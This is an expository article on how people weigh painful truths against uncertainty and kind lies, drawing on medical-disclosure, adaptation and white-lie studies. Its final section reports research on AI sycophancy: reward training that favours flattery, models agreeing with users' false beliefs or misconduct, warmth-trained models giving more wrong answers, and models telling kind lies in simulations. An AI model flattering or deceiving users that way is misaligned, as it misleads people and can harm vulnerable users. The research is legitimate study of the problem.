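People with two copies of ApoE4 and elevated amyloid had the highest average, 14.1, which is below the level that worries clinicians. Younger participants, women and people with a family history of the disease tended to score higher.

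People with an intermediate result had a higher risk than if the scan had found nothing, but a lower one than if their amyloid had been elevated. On average they were less troubled than people with elevated amyloid, which suggests that ambiguity wasn't the hardest thing to bear. However, an elevated level isn't definite bad news either, since many people who have it never develop dementia. It also made participants eligible for one of the drug trials, which may have made the result less distressing, but so did an intermediate level.

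In the Israeli study *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, Golan Shekhtman, Schnaider Beeri and colleagues (2025) questioned 199 people at high risk of dementia before an amyloid scan and again about six months after they learned the result. The 178 people who received good news became less anxious and less depressed. The 21 who received bad news also became slightly less anxious, and their depression did not change significantly.

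This is weaker evidence than it sounds that knowing the worst is better than waiting. The researchers asked the first set of questions on the day of the scan, when people were presumably more nervous about it than usual. They also asked about different things, first anxiety about a possible bad result and later anxiety after the actual one. Another 83 people had the scan but never completed the second questionnaire. With only 21 people in the group that matters, a few missing answers could change the finding.

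None of these participants had cognitive impairment. Kim, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional distress following amyloid PET result disclosure*, compared 21 people with normal cognition, 24 with mild cognitive impairment and 30 with dementia, on average about three months after they had learned their scan results. People with symptoms were more distressed about their results, with adjusted scores of about 20 compared with 9 in people with normal cognition, even after the researchers accounted for what the results were. General depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

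Kim and colleagues suggest that people without symptoms can still hope never to develop dementia, whereas a bad scan may turn a patient's suspicion into an expectation of decline. If so, certainty would hurt these patients more than doubt. But the study had no comparison group of patients who did not get their results, so it can't show whether those who did would have been happier not knowing.

Good news may not end the uncertainty for patients with symptoms. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with mild cognitive impairment found their condition more ambiguous after a scan showed no raised amyloid. They still had trouble remembering things but no longer had the most obvious explanation.

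### Getting used to something permanent

People may find bad news easier to live with once they stop hoping that their situation will improve. A colostomy is an operation that brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies but not others. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients with either kind for six months, starting a week after surgery. They predicted that people with irreversible colostomies would adapt more fully and end up happier, although their situation was objectively worse. According to the paper's subtitle, patients adapted to a permanent disability but not to a temporary one.

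All the patients in this study knew they had a colostomy. They differed in whether it might be reversed, so the result may have more to do with hope than with uncertainty. A patient who expects to be rid of the bag within months has little reason to learn to swim with it or to explain it to a new partner. She can put off adapting without being especially distressed by uncertainty. The two groups may also have had different illnesses, since surgeons don't choose at random whose colostomy can be reversed.

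Some patients describe the opposite experience. In interviews reported in *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, people with a temporary stoma said that it helped to know things would return to normal. One said that "if it were permanent I would definitely be more down". Another had adapted so well that they preferred keeping the stoma to risking an operation without guarantees. Whiteley, Stanaway and Randall (2026), in *Strategies for learning to live again*, write that little is known about how adaptation differs between people with temporary and permanent stomas, so any conclusions from this small body of work are tentative.

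The patient who said they would "definitely be more down" was also making a prediction. If Smith and colleagues are right, many patients who say this are wrong about how they would feel.

### Mistaken forecasts of feeling

People deciding whether to learn something painful have to rely on predictions of their own future emotions, which psychologists call affective forecasts, because they can't try out the bad news first. A common error when imagining an illness is to picture only the colostomy bag or the diagnosis, and forget that they would still have lunch, argue with their sister and watch television. People may also overlook how much they will get used to.

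Healthy people often rate medical conditions as worse than patients with those conditions do, and having lived with a condition doesn't always remove this difference. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies*, surveyed 195 people who had had colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they coped. Alternatively, current patients may be making the best of their situation, and people who have also lived with a reversal may be the better judges. We can't tell from the survey which group is right.

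People can also be too optimistic. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) asked people with new disabilities how they expected to feel later. In both studies, patients expected a significant improvement but reported little. It seems that healthy people overestimate how bad a disability is, while people who have just acquired one overestimate how quickly they will get over it. Bad news therefore does not always turn out better than people fear.

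Ruth, the imaginary patient who refused a useless test, shows how much a forecasting error can matter. She felt −25 while uncertain and expected to feel −100 if she learned she was ill and 0 if she learned she was healthy. At even odds, she expected to feel −50 on average after the test, so refusing it made sense given her forecast. Suppose, however, that she would adapt to the diagnosis and feel only −40 after a few months. Her average after the test would then be −20, slightly better than the −25 she feels without it.

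This also affects the evidence on hedonic value, which Kelly and Sharot measured with people's forecasts of how they would feel. Those forecasts may explain people's choices well even if they are poor guides to what people feel afterwards. But advice on whether to take a test should depend on what people would actually feel, and for how long.

Someone who fears that they won't be able to stop thinking about a bad scan may be right about the first three days, when Grill and colleagues found more intrusive thoughts after worse results. But they would probably be wrong to expect a year of depression, judging by the trial by Hartz and colleagues.

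### Suspecting an affair

Suspecting a partner of an affair is a common example of uncertainty that seems worse than the truth, but it is hard to study. Researchers can't make some people suspicious and show others proof. Comparing people who suspect an affair with people who have discovered one wouldn't show which state is worse, because the groups differ in other ways. Those who have discovered an affair may have left the marriage or had years to recover, and those who only suspect one may be naturally more anxious.

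Suspicion also differs from waiting for a test result in that an innocent partner can't easily prove it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her husband is having an affair, and that a guilty husband would confess a third of the time if asked. (Slepian's figures suggest that roughly a third of unfaithful partners tell the other person, though not necessarily because they asked.) If her husband denies it, the chance that he is guilty is

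(0.5 × ⅔) / (0.5 × ⅔ + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4

His denial has reduced her suspicion only from 50% to 40%. Asking can give her definite bad news but not definite good news. Tom wanted his test mainly for the chance of complete relief, and she can't get that by asking. She may do better to look for evidence that would clear her husband if he is innocent, such as proof that he was at his mother's.

This may be why, in the study described by Purdue University, some people talked to the partner they suspected and others avoided the subject. People who trust their partner to tell the truth can expect relief from asking, while those who don't may find it less painful to stop thinking about it, if they can.

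### When finding out brings relief

The shock experiments are the best evidence that uncertainty can be worse than definite bad news, and they have three features in common. Participants couldn't stop thinking about the question, because a symbol on a screen kept reminding them of it. The answer, when it came, removed all their uncertainty. And the bad outcome was brief enough that being sure of it did them little harm.

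Few real cases have all three. People at risk of Huntington's disease who never take the test seem able to put the question aside, since most plan their lives much as if they were healthy. They can often ignore the risk, but they couldn't ignore a bad result, and they would still have to wonder when the symptoms would start. But someone who has just noticed their hands twitching is already thinking about the disease, and may be more frightened of each new twitch than they would be of a diagnosis.

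A person like that has a good reason to seek bad news even if they care only about how they feel. This makes it much harder to identify people who value the truth for itself, because the painful-and-useless test requires the hedonic value H to be negative. If not knowing feels bad enough, H is positive for an uncertain answer, as it was for Tom. Someone who finds waiting worse than the worst answer would feel better knowing, whatever the answer. Some of the people in the British records who took the Huntington's test to reduce uncertainty may have been in this position.

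People who want relief from uncertainty can seem to care about truth, because they often insist on an honest answer. A man who can't sleep for worrying about a lump will get no relief from a doctor he suspects of softening the news. He sincerely asks for the truth because he needs an answer he can believe. But a lie would relieve him just as well for as long as he believed it, because his relief comes from believing the answer.

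## Kind lies and hard truths between people

People often learn a painful truth from someone who already knows it and has to decide what to say. Suppose Anna has spent six years writing a novel, and twelve publishers have rejected it. She asks her friend Ben whether it is any good, and he thinks it isn't. He could tell her that bluntly, but he also has at least four gentler options.

| | What Ben says | Is any of it false? | What Anna learns |
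|---|---|---|---|
| **White lie** | "I loved it. The publishers are wrong." | Yes | Nothing about Ben's real opinion |
| **Withholding** | "The dialogue is very funny." | No | Only the pleasant part of his opinion |
| **Gentle framing** | "The dialogue is very funny, but I don't think the book works." | No | His whole opinion |
| **Timing** | "Can we talk about it properly after your exam on Friday?" | No | His whole opinion, a few days later |

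A white lie is a statement the speaker believes is false but makes to benefit or spare the hearer. Withholding means leaving a truth unsaid without saying anything false. It can deceive Anna as effectively as a lie, because if she asks about the book and Ben praises only the dialogue, she may conclude that he liked the rest. Gentle framing becomes withholding if Ben softens his verdict so much that she misses it, and a delay becomes withholding if Friday comes and he never raises the subject. The review *Honest Behavior* (2023) includes controlling how much one discloses among the ways people handle this conflict, and notes that only some of these strategies are honest.

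Most experiments let people choose only between telling the truth and lying. This is a limitation, because many people in Ben's position would rather do neither.

### Lies that earn the hearer money

In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish altruistic white lies, which help the hearer but harm the liar, from Pareto white lies, which help both. Ben's praise would be a Pareto white lie if it spared them both an awkward evening, and an altruistic one if it helped the hearer but obliged Ben to read the sequel.

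*Who never tells a lie?* (Vanberg, 2015) describes Erat and Gneezy's test of Pareto lies, which benefit both the liar and the person lied to. A sender learned that a die had come up 2 and reported the number to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number. If the receiver picked 2, both players got $20, and otherwise both got $30. Only the sender knew these payoffs. A lie that the receiver believed would earn each player an extra $10, but 35% of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying in itself.

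Vanberg offers another explanation. A sender who expects the receiver to distrust the message can tell the truth to make the receiver guess wrong. When Vanberg repeated the experiment, many senders again told the truth, but the vast majority of them said they hadn't expected the receiver to follow their message. He then ran two small experiments that gave senders more reason to expect to be believed, and found no sign of an aversion to lying in itself.

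Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015), in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, avoided the problem by giving the hearer no decision to make. Each of 1,212 American online workers learned which of two groups they were in and reported it truthfully or falsely. In one version, a false report raised both players' pay from 10 to 15 cents, and 83% of workers lied. In the other, a false report cut the worker's pay from 10 to 9 cents and raised the hearer's from 10 to 30, and only 23% lied.

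So 17% told the truth when a lie would certainly have helped both players. These people were also more generous and cooperative in other games, so they probably weren't just indifferent to the other player. This is modest evidence that some people dislike lying in itself. However, five cents is a small temptation, and a false report that nobody acts on barely counts as a lie. The low figure for altruistic lies is harder to interpret, because some participants may have minded getting less than a third of what the other player got.

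Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, count 10 of 13 studies as finding some aversion to Pareto lies. They put Vanberg's study and the one by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues among the other three.

The lies in these games help the hearer by earning them money, not by comforting them, and a wrong guess made for any other reason would earn just as much. Ben's lie would help Anna only by giving her a pleasant false belief. The games can therefore show how people weigh honesty against helping someone, but not how much they value a comforting illusion.

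### How people judge a kind liar

In *Are liars ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) studied how people judge those who lie to help others. They call such lies "prosocial" and reserve "white lie" for trivial matters, so a lie about six years' work would be prosocial but not white. In their first study, 196 people rated a player in a similar number game. A truthful message would probably earn the player $2 and the partner nothing, while a lie would earn the player $1.75 and the partner $1. On a seven-point scale of moral character, players who lied scored 5.03 on average and those who told the truth scored 4.30. Participants still recognised the lie as dishonest, rating liars 3.50 for honesty and truth-tellers 5.06.

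It is unlikely that they simply disliked the truth-tellers' greed. In some versions of a later study with 269 online participants, the player earned $2 either way and so gained nothing by being honest. The ratings depended strongly on whether the lie helped the partner, and not on whether it cost the player money.

| | Player who lied | Player who told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **A lie would help the partner** | 4.88 | 3.90 |
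| **A lie would not affect the partner** | 3.62 | 4.64 |

In another study, a computer sometimes reversed the player's message, so that a well-meant lie could turn out badly. Good intentions raised ratings of moral character by 1.5 points and honesty by 1.0, but the outcome had no effect. If people judge real friendships the same way, they may think well of Ben for his praise even if it leads Anna to waste another six years.

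But Anna may not trust him as much. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) distinguish trust in a person's benevolence from trust in their integrity. According to a summary on the podcast Article to Audio, prosocial lies increased the first kind of trust and reduced the second. A woman who finds out Ben lied about her novel might still ask him to look after her children, but she has little reason to show him her next book.

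A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose half the manuscripts that Ben reads are good, and he always praises those. If he never praises a bad one, his praise proves that the book is good. If he also praises half of the bad ones, the chance that a book he praises is good is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = ⅔

If he praises everything, the chance is 50%, which the writer could have assumed without asking him. Ben's kindness therefore leaves him unable to reassure friends who have written good books.

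### When people want to be deceived

Levine (2022), in *Community standards of deception*, found that people accept deception, and want to be deceived themselves, when they think it prevents "unnecessary harm". According to Chicago Booth, whether the harm is unnecessary depends on how much suffering the truth would cause and how much the hearer could learn or gain from it in the long run, so people don't approve of every lie that spares somebody's feelings.

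In one of her experiments, a manager has a list of employees to lay off within the next month, and an employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask about the reorganisation. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When they read that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% thought so.

Levine identified eight kinds of situation in which most people accept a lie. They accept lying to someone who is emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth. They also accept lies that help a person save face in public or concentrate on something important, and lies about matters that are trivial, subjective or beyond the listener's control. One participant wanted friends to be honest about an outfit at home, where there was time to change, but not later at the bar.

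Levine asked some participants to answer as the speaker, others as the person being lied to, and others as outside judges. In all three groups, including those answering as the person being lied to, a majority endorsed deception when the truth would do considerable immediate harm and have little long-term value. One participant wrote that if a careless driver killed their dog, they would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep.

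This is fairly direct evidence that most people would rather not be told truths that are both painful and useless, though they may still value the truth to some extent. But the participants knew how the dog really died when they imagined the lie, so they could compare the two stories, which a deceived owner could not do.

People can also easily underestimate how useful a truth would be. If the employee knew about the layoffs, they could cancel an expensive honeymoon. The manager could also avoid lying by saying that nobody can discuss the reorganisation until it is final. Even if Anna can't improve her novel, the truth could be useful to her, because she might be about to give up her job to write another one. Ben may overlook this, and he has a selfish reason to think the truth useless, because that would excuse him from an unpleasant conversation.

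A truthful person can have selfish motives too. Levine and Munguia Gomez (2020), in *I'm Just Being Honest*, ran five experiments with real consequences, using advice and economic games. People were more likely to make a selfish choice when it was also the honest one. They seemed to do this more because they preferred honesty than because they wanted an excuse, but people who were honest also avoided finding out how their honesty affected others. If Ben tells Anna bluntly that her book is bad and then changes the subject, he may himself be avoiding painful information about how his words affected her.

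### Honest conversations go better than people expect

People may tell kind lies partly because they overestimate how badly others will take the truth. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, compared people's predictions about honest communication with what happened. In one experiment, as Chicago Booth describes it, participants had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* describes two others, in which people answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. In every experiment, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected.

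People make a similar mistake when they imagine having a colostomy and forget that they would get used to it. Ben may picture Anna's face when he gives his verdict, but not the hour afterwards when they talk about what to do next.

The experiments don't show that every hard truth would go equally well. Someone who is completely honest for three days may never be asked about a failed novel. Participants in the feedback experiment could presumably choose a fault that the other person could bear to hear. They were also told to be honest, so they could blame the researchers for any awkwardness, while Ben would be responsible for his own words.

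Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, conclude from a wider set of studies that honest feedback can strengthen relationships and help the hearer grow, particularly when the speaker's delivery makes the hearer receptive. They make an exception for truths that cause unnecessary harm, such as that you dislike a present someone gave you.

Some of the benefit may come from believing that the other person is honest. Le, Chee and Shimshock (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, studied both the honesty that partners expressed and the honesty they perceived in each other. If perceived honesty helps couples even when they misjudge it, a lie might also bring a couple closer for as long as the deceived partner believes it.

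### What doctors tell patients

Doctors once routinely lied to patients or withheld a diagnosis. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to staff at an American university hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual change over the second half of the twentieth century, particularly in Western medicine, from protecting patients to making decisions with them. Doctors had assumed that dying patients did not want to hear a poor prognosis or that hearing it would harm them. Research has since repeatedly found that patients value honesty about their prognosis.

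A doctor who names the disease can still mislead the patient about how it will develop. Levine and Schweitzer cite a 2012 study in which more than 55% of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts justified, and more than 10% told patients something untrue. The first figure shows how easily gentle framing can become deception. A doctor who says "we have several treatments to try" may be telling the truth, but a patient could take it to mean that one might be a cure.

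Cox and colleagues tested how people react when a doctor admits to being unsure. They showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor openly acknowledged uncertainty about the diagnosis in only one of the videos. That version left viewers about 1.1 points more worried on a ten-point scale, but 64% preferred it.

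The viewers' reasons for preferring this version are unclear. A patient who knows the doctor is unsure has more reason to come back if the symptoms continue, but viewers were not significantly more likely to say they would. Perhaps they wanted an accurate picture of their situation even though it was more worrying, which would be some evidence of cognitive value. They may also have been thinking of other uses for the information, such as asking for a second opinion. They were not real patients, and more than three quarters had been to university.

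Seriously ill people give more varied answers. For *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer*, Roick, Heise and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 German patients with advanced cancer. One would continue chemotherapy only if it had about an 80% chance of working, and so needed a frank prognosis to decide. Another didn't want to "delve too deeply" into the subject. Many were content to let the doctors choose the treatment, and one said, "what I don't know doesn't bother me".

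Some of these patients had not taken in what their doctors told them. One remembered nothing after hearing the diagnosis, and another did not know what kind of cancer they had. Several wanted a second conversation once the shock had passed. They would have learned more from a doctor who spread the information over two appointments than from one who explained everything at once, so delay isn't always a way to avoid telling the truth.

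### Families who know before the patient does

In some countries, doctors often tell the family first and let them decide what the patient should hear. China's Civil Code allows medical staff to explain a patient's condition to close relatives when telling the patient would be inappropriate. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *'Only to reconcile with it'*, interviewed 22 people treated for cancer in Chongqing. All of them wanted the truth about their diagnosis and prognosis, but they said doctors and relatives often suppressed it. Some still avoided any further detail about the disease.

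All 22 agreed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers interviewed only people who already knew their diagnosis. They could not include patients whose families had kept it from them, and nobody knows how many of those patients would have been grateful. The Chinese and German studies are also too small to show how preferences differ between the two countries.

Patients who expect comforting lies can lose trust in their doctors. In the interviews, one 51-year-old patient said that "you can only trust 40% of what doctors say", because doctors have to give patients hope. Such a patient will discount good news along with bad.

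Relatives may also be poor judges of what a patient wants. In the Saudi survey, fewer people would tell a relative about an incurable disease than would want to hear about their own. If their relatives want to know as often as they do, some of them would keep the news from a relative who wanted it.

### Asking how much a patient wants to know

Since patients differ, many medical schools teach doctors to ask. A widely used method is SPIKES, which Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published in 2000 for breaking bad news to cancer patients. Its name stands for six steps:

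- **Setting:** find a private place and enough time.
- **Perception:** ask what the patient already understands.
- **Invitation:** ask how much the patient wants to know.
- **Knowledge:** give the news in plain words and small amounts.
- **Emotions:** respond to how the patient feels.
- **Strategy and summary:** agree on what to do next.

The invitation lets a patient ask for every detail, a rough outline or only the treatment plan. Roick and colleagues recommend that doctors explore these preferences before discussing diagnosis and treatment, and note that patients' needs can change. Someone who at first declines to hear a prognosis may want it later, when deciding whether to continue chemotherapy.

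### The right not to know

A patient who declines the invitation is exercising what ethicists call the right not to know. Under the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, people are entitled to know any information collected about their health, but doctors must also respect a wish not to be told. In exceptional cases, national law can restrict either right in the patient's interests. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, and Britain has not. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about important risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives, but need not discuss the risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not.

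Roberto Andorno argued in 2004 that the right not to know follows from autonomy, since people should be able to decide for themselves what to learn about their own bodies. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood had argued in 2001 that autonomy cannot support such a right, because people need information to control their lives. Their argument is strongest when a patient must make a decision that nobody else can make well, such as how much sickness to accept for a few more weeks of life. It is weaker for somebody at risk of Huntington's disease who has considered what they would do with a test result and decided they would rather not know.

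The right not to know also has limits when other people are affected. A man who doesn't want to know whether he has HIV may infect his partner. In families with Huntington's disease, one person's test result can reveal that a relative has the gene too. Suppose a woman's grandfather had the disease and her father has chosen not to take the test. If she takes it and learns she has inherited the gene through him, he must have it too. He can remain ignorant only if she hides her result from him, perhaps for years.

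A further objection is that patients can't decline information without already knowing something about it. A woman who says "don't tell me" has not made much of a choice if she thinks the doctor means a minor side effect and the news is that she is dying. But if the doctor explains what kind of news it is so that she can decide, there may be little left to decline. Even being asked can reveal the result. Suppose 10% of patients have a bad result. If the doctor asks all of those patients how much they want to know, but only one in nine of the others, a patient who is asked has a 50% chance of having a bad result.

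Doctors can avoid much of this problem by asking every patient whether they want to know the result, and by asking before the test, when the doctor doesn't know it either and the question can't hint at it. A patient who is told what the test might find, and what she could do about it, knows enough to make a reasonable choice. This works less well for findings that nobody was looking for, such as a tumour that shows up on a scan of an injured back, unless the doctor mentioned the possibility beforehand.

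Ben could have taken the same precaution by asking Anna, before he read the novel, whether she wanted encouragement or a frank assessment. She could have answered without learning what he thought of it.

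## How AI assistants behave when the truth hurts

Anna could also ask an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for an opinion of her novel. Its answer may be no franker than Ben's, even though it has no friendship to protect, because assistants tend to approve of what users say and do more readily than other people would. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

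### How users' approval can reward flattery

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the main steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
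2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like.
3. The assistant produces many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score from the reward model.

Suppose many writers ask about weak manuscripts and compare a frank answer with a flattering one, and 60% of them prefer the flattering one. A reward model typically assumes that

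P(flattering answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ is its score for the flattering answer and r₂ its score for the frank one. A 60% share implies that r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. That is a small difference, but an assistant that simply maximises its score will flatter every writer, including the 40% who preferred frankness. Developers usually limit how far this training can change an assistant, which weakens the effect without reversing it.

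An assistant can become dishonest even if nobody wants it to. A writer often can't tell whether praise is deserved, and may sincerely think the flattering answer is better. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison of answers doesn't record why somebody preferred one, or how strongly. So a writer who mildly enjoys the praise counts as much as one who is about to quit her job because of it.

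There is some evidence that ratings reward agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier work in which people's recorded preferences could favour answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful. Ratings may not be the only cause, though. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) suggests that models may also learn from human conversations in which people soften the truth to be kind.

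### How sycophantic the models are

Naveed and Fain tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with three sets of instructions. In the first set, they told the model to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. In the second, they told it to be supportive and disagree only gently, and in the third, to agree with the user even if that meant getting the facts wrong.

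| Instructions | Correct on general-knowledge questions | Correct on questions about common falsehoods, after a user kept pressing a different answer | Cleared both people in the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Put accuracy first** | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| **None** | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| **Be supportive** | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| **Agree with the user** | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The instructions changed whether the model kept to a correct answer when a user objected, but they hardly changed its general knowledge. The last column shows how often the model told both people in a conflict that they were not in the wrong, after reading a separate account from each.

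In another of their tests, which resembles Anna's situation, the model gave feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with or without a comment from the user. With no special instructions, among the comparisons that showed a difference, its feedback was kinder 80% of the time when the user claimed to have written the piece and 95% of the time when the user claimed to like it. If the comments had no effect, both figures would be about 50%. Anna may get a franker opinion if she doesn't say who wrote the novel.

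The results of such tests may also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared how models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek responded to the same prompts through the ordinary chat application and through the interface for software developers. As the title indicates, sycophancy differed between the two, so a test that uses only the developer interface may not show what ordinary users get.

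The widest comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), did use that interface. It sent 102 models from 17 companies questions about economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another player. Each question mentioned which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. The paper found no significant trend since 2024.

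It is harder to say how much an assistant *should* agree, but human answers give some idea. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers to about 3,000 requests for personal advice with people's answers to the same requests. Among those that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, 39% of the human answers and about 87% of the models' answers approved.

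The paper describes the overall difference as "49% more often", which could suggest a rise from the human rate of 39% to only 58%. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, explains that the difference must be in percentage points, because the most approving model reached 94%, 55 points above the human rate.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case where someone left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". Reddit users may be harsher than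 most people, but the researchers found similar results when they used judgements from online workers instead.

These tests mostly concern mistaken beliefs and bad behaviour rather than painful news. *AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) included situations in which an AI could lie to spare somebody's feelings, to gain something or to protect a reputation. In 2,160 simulated conversations, all six models were fully truthful less than half the time, and some lying persisted even when the instructions put honesty first. The researchers counted concealment and vagueness as partial lies, so some of these answers were what we have called withholding. They also gave the models a reason to lie, and had another model play the human. The result shows that models could tell kind lies in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how often current assistants tell them to real users.

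### Whether warmth costs accuracy

People who are upset may want an assistant to be warm, and it can be warm without saying anything false. Ben could have given Anna his whole opinion gently. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether language models can be both warm and truthful.

Researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, sometimes with a personal remark added.

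| What the user added to the question | Extra wrong answers from the warm models |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 7.4 percentage points |
| **Admiration or deference towards the model** | 5.2 points |
| **A wrong belief** | 11.0 points |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 points |
| **A wrong belief and an emotion** | 12.1 points |

In one illustration, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the version trained to be warmer expresses sympathy and agrees. Other errors could be dangerous. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes asking models about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most call it a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response".

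Retraining a model can damage it in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

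This is good evidence that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, particularly when a user is sad. It doesn't show that the models were choosing comfort over truth, since hearing that the Earth is flat would comfort few people. A more likely explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns to avoid contradicting users.

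The results also don't show that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy. The researchers didn't test the latest models, and companies may use more sophisticated training. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, the effect was smaller and less consistent. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though nobody yet knows how well this would work.

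### The GPT-4o update and what has changed since

Sycophancy became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. In a headline that Cheng and colleagues cite, the BBC called the updated ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic. Flattery can do serious harm if a user is deluded or suicidal, and Cheng and colleagues mention reports that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide.

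OpenAI published an analysis of the episode the following month. Lee (2026) cites it in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* as evidence that rewarding the answers people like makes models sycophantic.

Developers have since reported progress. According to an online fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous version, but also names a fault that seems to be its opposite, "wet blanket" responses. A model that finds something wrong with every plan is no more honest than a sycophantic one.

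These reports seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no trend since 2024, but the two may be measuring different things. A model could stop encouraging people's delusions and still list more reasons for an investment than against it. Naveed and Fain found that different kinds of sycophancy don't always occur together. Their model validated users equally often whether it was told to be supportive or to agree, but it was much more likely to accept a user's questionable assumptions when told to agree.

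Simple instructions can also reduce sycophancy, though users may not choose to use them. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation, reported in October 2026, in which telling chatbots not to just agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

### What people ask for and what they choose

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them, and no other value reached 25%.

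But they meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the AI to share unpopular views. They also weren't asked about painful truths. Someone who asks for truthfulness may only want the AI to stop making up facts, and might still prefer not to hear that their novel is bad.

People can prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of uncertainty, even when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed American online workers pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know about. In one answer, ChatGPT admitted that it might not know, and the other answer was confident and false. Participants knew which answer was false but preferred it about 70% of the time. The figure was 68% in a version where participants then had to judge whether a sentence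 in their chosen answer was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

In another experiment, participants chose between an ordinary answer and the same answer with its true statements underlined and its false ones crossed out. About 60% preferred the ordinary version, but 51% did when they would have to judge a sentence afterwards. So people seem to value accuracy a little more when they have a use for it.

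These experiments show that people sometimes give a higher rating to an answer they know is false, which is a problem for any training method that relies on ratings. They don't show that people want to be deceived. The false answers weren't comforting, and participants already knew that the confident answer was false, so it couldn't mislead them. They may have been judging only which answer looked better.

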